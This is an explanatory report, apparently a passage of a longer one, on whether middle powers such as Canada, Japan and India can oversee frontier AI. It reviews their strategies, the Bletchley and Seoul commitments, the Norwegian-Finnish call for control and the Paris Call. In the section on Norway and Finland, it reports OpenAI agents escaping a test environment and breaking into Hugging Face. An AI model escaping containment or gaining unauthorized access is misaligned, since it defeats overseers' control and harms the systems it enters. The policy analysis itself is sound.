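# Whether middle powers can act as stewards of frontier AI

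## Middle powers, frontier AI and the meaning of stewardship

Stewardship of frontier AI means taking lasting responsibility for overseeing the most capable AI models. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models, but a failure or misuse could harm people anywhere. Middle powers are states or blocs outside those two countries whose market, industry, expertise or diplomacy gives them some influence over the technology, such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. To act as stewards, they would have to oversee models that they neither own nor host.

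### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. General-purpose means that one model can draft a contract, write software and explain a blood test, whereas older systems did a single job. Because the technology keeps improving, a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and some have based it on compute, the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that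 many, and 30,000 such chips would need about 39 days. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

Training settles most of what a model can do. The developer feeds it vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts that data well. The developer then trains it further, for example to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The effects of training carry over to every product that uses the model, and Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals them.

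A government can intervene during training if the developer is in its jurisdiction. It can require a licence, send inspectors or halt a training run. Australia and Kenya cannot, because the companies making the decisions are outside their jurisdiction. They can still set terms for the sale and use of the finished model. Those terms may also affect training if the developer finds it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than two, though scholars disagree about how often that happens.

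Supercomputing capacity and leading AI models are concentrated in the United States and China. The two countries together host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. It also says they produced 73 leading models in 2024, about 85% of the total, against 13 for the rest of the world. For 2025, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count by South Korea's science ministry of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Brookings adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Schwab and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 10²⁶ operations and found no frontier developer headquartered in any of their twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July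 2026.

The gap in spending makes a quick reversal unlikely. Private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Brookings, although the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The European Union's programme for large AI computing centres totals about €30 billion in public and private money.

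### What the United States requires of developers

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier developers. Lawmakers still disagreed about what one should contain and whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Binding duties therefore come mainly from state legislatures. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois as the states that set the baseline. Depending on the state, developers must publish safety plans, report critical incidents or, in Illinois, undergo audits. The federal government has relied on developers' consent. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre test early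 versions of their models. Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, which President Trump ordered in June.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems without permission. An internal team checks that these controls work and repairs faults, and an independent external auditor examines the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives both reports. The accord is voluntary, and its text only suggests that it may make sense "over time"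 to turn the steps into law. It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*; the companies will meet to set standards themselves. None of the four layers gives foreign governments a right to see the results.

The US government can compel AI developers to act. In June 2026 it used an export-control directive to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models, though the order set no standard for how the company should build them. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to accept independent audits and report incidents, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend their work if a catastrophic risk were imminent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, but the president can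 veto it, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers pool their markets and admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits, in a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Gideon Rachman is more doubtful, arguing in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make matters worse. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks these states can do useful work on how people deploy models but very little on how companies develop them. Much of this disagreement is about who would lose more if a developer left a market. A large bloc can threaten a company's revenue, but the bloc's own hospitals, banks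 and ministries would lose the service, so the threat weakens as they come to rely on it.

### Two definitions of a middle power

The term "middle power" is much older than AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that it has no consensus definition, no accepted threshold and no agreed list of countries. Among scholars of diplomacy, the best-known account is Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal's *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), which argues that a state becomes a middle power through its conduct. As Efstathopoulos summarises that conduct in *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (2018), such a state presents itself as a good international citizen, seeks multilateral agreements and helps to manage crises. Because it lacks a great power's resources, it concentrates on a few subjects, supplies ideas and initiative, and builds coalitions. Cooper, Higgott and Nossal distinguished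 three roles in this work, with a catalyst starting an initiative, a facilitator gathering others behind it, and a manager building the institution that keeps it going.

Critics have called this definition circular, because it identifies middle powers by a kind of diplomacy and then identifies that diplomacy as what middle powers do. Efstathopoulos tries to repair it by adding that the state must also be able to secure the outcomes it wants. A government that hosts AI summits without changing any developer's behaviour would meet the original definition but not this added requirement. Revising his earlier view, Higgott (2026) writes that the image of middle powers as good citizens was always overstated and is now out of date, and that today's middle powers hedge between the great powers issue by issue.

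Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. It is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of frontier models, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it leverage over how others deploy those models and what their developers must demonstrate. They count a jurisdiction as a host only if a company headquartered there has trained a model at or above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An outsider can check this more easily than whether a state is a good citizen, but the answer depends on third-party estimates of training compute, and one company's next training run can change it.

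Which countries count as middle powers depends on which of these definitions is used. *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations* (Jordaan, 2003) lists Australia, Canada, Norway and Sweden as settled cases, but not Britain or France, which have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. Higgott still finds it "somewhat cavalier" to call France a middle power. In the AI economy, however, both countries qualify. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) assumes that Britain is a middle power and discusses how it should use that position.

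France and Britain are both borderline cases. France is home to Mistral AI, which trains its own general-purpose models, and stays on the list only because outside estimates put those models below the compute threshold. A single larger training run would remove it, even if French diplomacy and law did not change. Britain has Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Alphabet, an American company. Whether Britain hosts a frontier developer therefore depends on whether one goes by the location of the laboratory or the nationality of its owner. The owner's nationality is probably the better guide to which government could stop a release.

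The European Union fits the economic definition well, since it writes and enforces rules for a large market, but it fits the diplomatic one badly because Cooper, Higgott and Nossal were describing the foreign policy of states. Schwab and colleagues map the Union's instruments alongside those of France and Germany, so a member state can count both on its own and as part of the bloc. The economic definition is more useful for oversight because it identifies governments that face the same obstacle. The diplomatic definition is still useful for describing how they respond to it.

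### From influence to trusteeship

Influence, regulation, stewardship and trusteeship are easy to confuse. Suppose a landlord owns an old boiler in the cellar of a block of flats, and the tenants will suffer if it bursts. A tenant who persuades the landlord to arrange a safety check, or threatens to move out, has influence. The city regulates when it sets a safety rule and fines landlords who break it. A steward is a neighbour who doesn't own the boiler but looks after it for the whole building, year after year, by reading the gauge every week, keeping a log, warning the others and calling the engineer. A trustee would take legal control of the boiler, could use that control only for the benefit of the tenants named in the deed, and would have to show them the accounts.

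Regulation and stewardship can overlap. A city that inspects boilers for decades on behalf of their users does both. Stewardship has to last, so a single fine or a speech at a summit is not enough. Trusteeship has a long history in international politics, mostly over territories, but no state holds a frontier model in trust.

The neighbour in the cellar can do her job only under certain conditions, and applying those conditions to states gives five tests. The tests can be used to compare cases that otherwise have little in common, though no treaty sets them out.

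- Access to information. The neighbour needs a key to the cellar. A state needs to examine the model, preferably before release, and to see the developer's own test results and incident reports. Access that a company grants as a favour counts for less than access by right.
- Technical competence. She must be able to read the gauge. A state needs specialists and computing power of its own, enough to notice when a developer's reassuring result is wrong.
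- Authority to make a developer or another state act. Someone must be able to have the boiler shut off. A government passes if it can require a repair, a delay or a withdrawal and can impose a real cost on refusal. Advice does not pass, even when developers usually follow it.
- Independence from those overseen. A neighbour who gets a discount on her rent may hesitate to complain. The same goes for a government that relies on the developer for investment or public services, or on the developer's home state for its defence.
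- Accountability to those protected. The tenants should be able to question her and replace her. A state needs to publish what it finds, where it safely can, and to answer to the people who bear the risk.

Passing one test can make it harder for a state to pass another. A developer may open its models to an agency precisely because the agency cannot punish it, and may withdraw access if the agency gains that power. Competence without authority is already common. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings. Accountability raises a separate difficulty. If a British government oversees a model badly, a Kenyan who uses that model cannot vote it out as British voters can, and stewardship on behalf of others would have to include her.

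## How Canada, Japan and India describe their role in national AI strategies

A government that can't build a frontier model may still pursue sovereignty, access or stewardship. National strategies mix these aims, though each leads to different spending. Sovereignty means having AI under one's own control, so that no foreign company or government can switch it off or read the data. A data centre in Alberta serves this aim. Access means getting useful AI, even if it was built elsewhere, to people and countries that would otherwise go without, for example by funding cheap computing time for a start-up in Pune. Stewardship means overseeing models that others build, for example by funding a laboratory that tests an American model before its release.

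Sovereignty has become the most common of these framings. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, defines a "sovereign AI" strategy as one that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A middle power can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with others, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Each option would give a country more control over the AI its own people use, without requiring it to examine a model for anyone else's benefit.

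### Carney's speech at Davos

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed that middle powers form a different coalition for each issue, an approach he called "variable geometry" (full text in World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026*, 2026). He said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a smaller country negotiates from weakness when it deals with one of them alone.

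Carney mentioned AI twice. He listed it among the fields where Canada was speeding up investment, and he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that "we won't ultimately be forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He was warning about dependence on a supplier, and he did not mention unsafe models, testing before release or duties on developers.

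He set a standard for judging what came next when he said middle powers should build "what we claim to believe in" and avoid the mere "performance of sovereignty".

### Canada's strategy and its budget

On 4 June 2026, the Canadian government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), known as AI for All. It covers protection from harm, training, business adoption, computing capacity, support for Canadian companies and foreign alliances. At the launch, Prime Minister Mark Carney said foreign suppliers could obtain Canadian data and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage in the market while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back" (WTOP News, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026).

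Most of the strategy is about changing what Canadians do. About 12% of Canadian businesses use AI, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. It also presents safety as a way to raise adoption. The government argues that people won't adopt technology they think is dangerous, so a country that protects them can "move faster, not slower". It has reason to worry about trust, since half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. But a government that pursues safety to raise adoption may be tempted to reassure people without protecting them, because protecting them sometimes means telling them to stop using a product.

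Canada's strategy mentions frontier developers mainly in one commitment, in which the government promises to "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and foreign partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national-security threats. This is the closest the strategy comes to stewardship of foreign models, and it depends on the companies' cooperation.

The obvious body for such work is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024. In the strategy, the government promises C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". That would help with competence, and with accountability if the institute publishes its findings. The government does not promise the institute a right to see models before release or a power to delay them.

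Computing and adoption get far more money than the safety institute, which gets C$50 million. The strategy adds C$700 million to a fund that gives smaller companies affordable computing power. It also counts more than C$2 billion of existing federal investment in computing. Regional programmes to spread AI through the economy get C$500 million, and another C$500 million goes into a fund that can buy shares in promising Canadian AI companies. *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton get nearly C$350 million. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI gets C$50 million.

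These sums are hard to total. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) put the spending at more than C$2 billion but noted that the government had mixed new measures with ones it had already announced. On that figure, the institute's share is at most 2.5%. The small share shows which aim the government thinks needs large sums, but it isn't proof of neglect, because testing a model costs much less than running a data centre.

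Some of the spending on sovereignty could also help with oversight. Canada plans to build a public supercomputer, which could supply the computing power that an institute needs to test large models. However, the government describes it as a resource for researchers and smaller businesses, and has not reserved any of it for testing foreign models. In its strategy, the government also praises LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that can oversee agents, the AI systems that frontier companies are now deploying to carry out tasks on their own. If it succeeds, Canada will have expertise that few other states can match, but this expertise would not give the government authority over the companies deploying the agents.

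The government also wants to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI, which may make stewardship harder. Its reasons are that open-source AI is cheaper, users can adapt it, and outsiders can examine it. These are good arguments for access, and outside examination also helps an overseer. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them. An overseer would therefore have to find any dangerous ability in a near-frontier model before its release, and Canada has not given its institute the right to examine models that early.

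### Solomon's speech and the Cohere stake

In October 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, spoke at Chatham House in London. The event page, Chatham House's *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026), listed his themes as "trust, opportunity and sovereign control", the three principles of the June strategy. Chatham House later summarised the speech as a call for like-minded countries to form coalitions that would build and govern secure, democratic technology. The call to govern technology goes further than the Davos speech did, but in the summary it refers to technology the coalitions build themselves. By then Canada had also signed a joint call, led by Norway and Finland, for control of frontier models.

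Canada and Germany formed one such coalition in February 2026, when they launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to share AI models, digital infrastructure, capital and research. They also plan common standards for evaluating AI, which could be useful for oversight if other countries adopt them. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, has since bought the German company Aleph Alpha with both governments' support. TAG24's *Canada PM Carney pushes back against US tech giants* valued the combined firm at around $20 billion.

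At the end of October, Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) reported that Canada was buying a stake in Cohere. Canada's AI strategy had already argued that the country should take shares in its best technology firms, as France, Japan and the United States do. It had also promised to use government purchases to help Canadian AI companies grow. The government may therefore invest in Cohere, buy from it and, through the safety institute, test its models. If the institute reported a serious fault in those models, the government's shares could lose value. Canada would be more financially independent when testing an American model, but it would have to consider its trade with the United States.

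Outside scrutiny of Canadian policy looks thin so far. Hogg (2026) reports in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* that Solomon himself graded the government's year of AI policy in September at ALL IN, an industry conference. Kervin (2026) reports in *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* that Carney has since appointed a council of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders. The council can tell ministers they are wrong, but its role is advisory.

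### Japan and India

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. The government mainly worried that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using the technology, although the law also names crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as dangers. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines. Under the law, the cabinet adopted a basic plan in December 2025 to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The largest sums go to industry. In 2024 the government announced more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal year 2030.

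Japan has addressed frontier developers more directly than Canada has in its strategy. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, have their systems tested, and report publicly on what the systems can and cannot safely do. Its aim is stewardship, since it applies to companies in other countries and is meant to protect people everywhere. Because the code is voluntary, it gives Japan influence over developers but no authority. Japan also opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, which publishes guidance on testing.

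India's policy is mostly about access. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". Its original budget was about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. It allocated 44% of that to computing capacity, much of it for start-ups and researchers who could not otherwise afford it, and 0.2%, or about 205 million rupees, to work on "safe and trusted" AI. Later budgets may have changed these shares, but only a very large change would make safety a main purpose of the mission. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "Innovation over Restraint" and rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a separate AI law.

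In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host the international AI summit. The meeting drew 250,000 participants, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute. Britain hosted the first summit in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. India called its own the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while others covered sharing AI resources, social inclusion and economic growth. India thus used a forum that began with the risks of frontier models to argue that more countries should benefit from those models. The Centre considers the summit significant but points out that it left American and Chinese control of the technology in place.

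The three governments' answers to the same four questions are set side by side below.

| | Canada | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What danger does it name? | Dependence on foreign suppliers; also deepfakes, misuse of data and cyber threats | Falling behind; also crime, data leaks and copyright infringement | Exclusion from AI that a few countries and companies control |
| Whose conduct is to change? | Canadian businesses, which should adopt AI; online services, through promised laws | Japanese businesses and agencies, which should use more AI; frontier developers, through a voluntary code | Indian developers and users; countries and companies that could share resources |
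| What role does the state claim? | Builder, investor, customer and leader of a coalition | Promoter at home and broker of voluntary rules abroad | Provider of shared computing and voice of the Global South |
| What does it fund? | C$700 million more for smaller firms' computing; C$500 million for regional adoption; C$50 million for the safety institute | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | 44% of the original mission budget for computing; 0.2% for safe and trusted AI |

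Canada describes its role mainly in terms of sovereignty, and India mainly in terms of access. Japan combines industrial policy at home with a modest form of stewardship abroad. Seeking access makes oversight harder, a problem its supporters seldom discuss. A government that asks American companies for cheaper or wider use of their best models is in a poor position to demand that the same companies delay those models.

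### Whether Canada has a working AI law

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives criticizes Canada for going to the summit in India without "a functioning AI law". The criticism does not mention the June strategy, which promises new laws, so it may no longer hold.

In 2022 the Canadian government introduced a bill for a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It would have placed duties on "high-impact" AI systems, a category officials would define later. ChatGPT came out a few months afterwards, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems as well. Critics said the bill was vague and that the government had consulted too few people in drafting it. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives blames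 the bill's failure on consultations that industry dominated and that left out workers and civil society.

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that the old bill was "edging more towards the European model". The government now prefers to build its own capacity, legislate against particular harms and join coalitions issue by issue. One argument for this approach is that a law about deepfakes can pass before Parliament agrees on a definition of high-impact AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) has promised stronger privacy law and an online safety regime that would cover chatbots, and the government introduced a bill against non-consensual sexual deepfakes in December 2025.

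The critics accept part of this. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives writes that governments "do not always need new laws" and lists human rights, labour, consumer and competition law as tools they could already use. Its complaint is that Canada doesn't use them against powerful companies. Other critics cited by the Council on Foreign Relations object that much of the strategy is voluntary and that nobody has the job of coordinating national security across it.

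Canadian privacy and criminal law already apply to some uses of AI, and a duty to keep chatbots safe could bind a foreign company that offers one in Canada. The charge is therefore too broad if it means that Canadian law doesn't cover AI at all, but it is fair about frontier oversight. The laws promised in June deal with what happens to Canadians' data and what people encounter online. None would let an official inspect a new model before its release, or order a developer to repair or withhold it because it could help someone attack a power grid. The dead bill might not have done so either, since its most important definitions had not been written.

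### The June 2026 meeting in Ottawa

In mid-June, officials, advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversaw. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in developing AI capabilities, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser said Canada didn't have "the right chips", apparently meaning bargaining chips, and needed a coalition of middle powers to get them.

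This was the opinion of one anonymous adviser who wanted Canada to do more, but it seems accurate as a description of Canada's position. Canada has no statute that would let it order a foreign developer to stop. The company it could most easily pressure is Cohere, which its own strategy aims to help grow. The United States, meanwhile, had used its authority to force Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

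Another speaker at the meeting gave a reason for trying anyway, reporting after a trip to California that some people working on frontier models were worried about the pace of development, did not trust the American government to act in good faith, and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". Such employees could give an overseer useful information, though they could not make commitments for their companies.

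Carney may have been considering a different arrangement. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States at the G7 summit that week, and according to BetaKit, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Such a coalition would have some of the authority that Canada lacks. But Canada would then be overseeing American companies in a coalition led by those companies' own government, five months after Carney warned at Davos against relying on a hegemon.

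## The Norwegian-Finnish call for control and the Paris Call of 2026

An adviser at the June meeting in Ottawa had argued that Canada needed a coalition of middle powers to gain any leverage over AI development. By November Canada had signed two international declarations on frontier AI, the first led by Norway and Finland in September and the second led by France. Governments and companies had been making joint statements about frontier models since 2023, and some of the earlier promises, as written, were stronger than the new ones.

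### Bletchley and Seoul

The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each government decide whether to act at all.

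A smaller group went further the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and others agreed to let government agencies test new models before and after release, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The agencies would come from ten countries, including Canada, Japan and Singapore, and from the European Union. China had signed the declaration but did not join this arrangement.

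At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies and states made separate promises. Sixteen companies, some of them Chinese or Emirati, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, the companies also agreed to be open about their approach to safety. Freshfields, another law firm, thought it significant that American and Chinese companies had accepted the same terms, though these were voluntary.

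The states promised less. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers also expected their AI safety institutes to share test data and make testing guidelines compatible. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* found that the ministers' statement gave few specifics.

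Nobody can say with much confidence how well the companies have kept the Seoul promise, because its signatories appointed no one to check. Each company decides which risks are too great and whether it has reduced them enough. Suppose a developer finds that its model can guide an amateur through part of making a pathogen, trains the model to refuse such requests, and releases it. The developer will say it has reduced the risk enough, and an outsider who disputes this has no agreed measure to cite.

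Governments could have supplied that measure. In Seoul they recognised their role in identifying risk thresholds, but CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* was still urging them to take the "first steps" before they met again in February 2025. They did not do so in Paris. Olson complained in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that about 60 countries signed a statement mostly about economic opportunity, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign even that. She quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who wanted governments to turn the voluntary commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results.

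### What Norway and Finland asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The leaders who signed the September call cited incidents like this, with systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", as a reason for acting.

AI developers had also been saying alarming things. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He made the comparison in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a week after a safety researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of development. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call for control on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General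 Assembly.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in full on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, would fit on a sheet of paper. It contains three demands, each addressed to a different party.

The leaders first call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, since a company can only oblige its own engineers to run tests. Obliging every developer to do so would take legislation, which the leaders did not promise. The Jakarta Post reported that they had urged binding safety measures, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes more precisely that the call is not itself binding and creates no mandatory testing regime.

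The leaders also want companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". Developers and evaluators could easily disagree about what is sufficient. A developer might let an outside laboratory send questions to the finished model, which refuses dangerous requests. The laboratory might want a version that doesn't refuse, since a thief who stole the model weights could train the refusals away. The call has no procedure for settling such a dispute, so in practice the developer would decide.

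The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Signatories could begin much of this work without permission from Washington or Beijing. If an AI agent broke into a hospital in Oslo and a bank in Nairobi, for instance, two reports in the same format might show that it had used the same method. But some of the most useful reports would concern failures inside a developer's own test environment, and Norway and Kenya can't compel an American company to write those.

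The part about expertise in every region matters most to countries such as Kenya, which would otherwise have to rely on another government's assurance that a model was safe. The leaders also address a worry India raised at its own summit by saying they want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits.

Finally, the leaders ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to set standards, enable verification (having another party check that a commitment is being kept) and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call doesn't define any thresholds, but one might be the ability to take over a company's network without human help. This demand depends on the testing access in the first demand, because the institution would need to know that a model had crossed a threshold before it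 could convene states. Even with that access, the power to convene states would not let the institution stop a release.

Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. The comparison holds only if outsiders can inspect AI models about as reliably as they inspect nuclear facilities. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the leaders did not directly ask for slower development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies these governments hoped to oversee, had asked for it only days before.

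### Who signed and who stayed out

The call opened with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland, its president and prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore also signed, as did the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call remains open to other leaders.

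The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea and every country in Latin America were missing from the launch. The absence of the United States and China, where the developers are, does the most damage. Two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Fear of regulation explains the absence of Britain, France and Japan less well. Britain runs one of the best-known institutes for testing models, and Japan had led the Hiroshima AI Process.

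The signatories have more in common with Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, than with either superpower. He said that his country wants to use AI well, and that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". The same reasoning applies to almost any state that imports its AI.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the September call as part of its groundwork.

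France was the only new country among the six, since Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain had already signed in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the Paris Call also added companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They range from OpenAI and Anthropic, which train frontier models, to Synthesia, which makes software for generating videos. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had accepted government testing at Bletchley three years earlier.

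The first of the three commitments is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Governments, developers and researchers would build it on existing work, including that of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The evaluations would focus on misuse in cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and ways people could lose control of a system. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection.

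That collection could be the most useful thing to come out of Paris. A ministry in Nairobi that wants to compare two models may now have to read two companies' reports on different tests. With a shared format, it could compare both models on the same test. The exception for sensitive results is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent would also help people trying to make one. But companies could also use the exception to withhold embarrassing results, unless someone else decides what counts as sensitive.

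Under the second commitment, the signatories will strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments plan confidential whistleblower channels so that employees can report a model they think is dangerous without fear of reprisal. These would let the worried employees described at the Ottawa meeting pass on evidence, though French or Norwegian law may offer little protection to an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

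The third commitment divides responsibilities between developers and policymakers. Developers will tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models. They will also strengthen internal supervision and build ways to interrupt a model's operation. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

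A shutdown mechanism is easiest to provide for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It doesn't help with an open-weight model once other people have copied it. A company could also promise to install a shutdown mechanism without agreeing to let Canada or France use it.

The signatories to the Paris Call do not seem to have set a deadline. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The signatories agreed to study a mechanism for international cooperation but did not create a follow-up body.

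The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussion, as did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, but their governments did not sign. According to Libnanews, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. This may help explain why Japan did not sign, though the Japanese company Sakana AI did.

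Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the European Union had no official representative on the list of participants. This was strange because the president of the European Commission had signed the September call, and the Union has more legal power over developers than any of the six countries that signed in Paris.

### Promises, requests and things to explore

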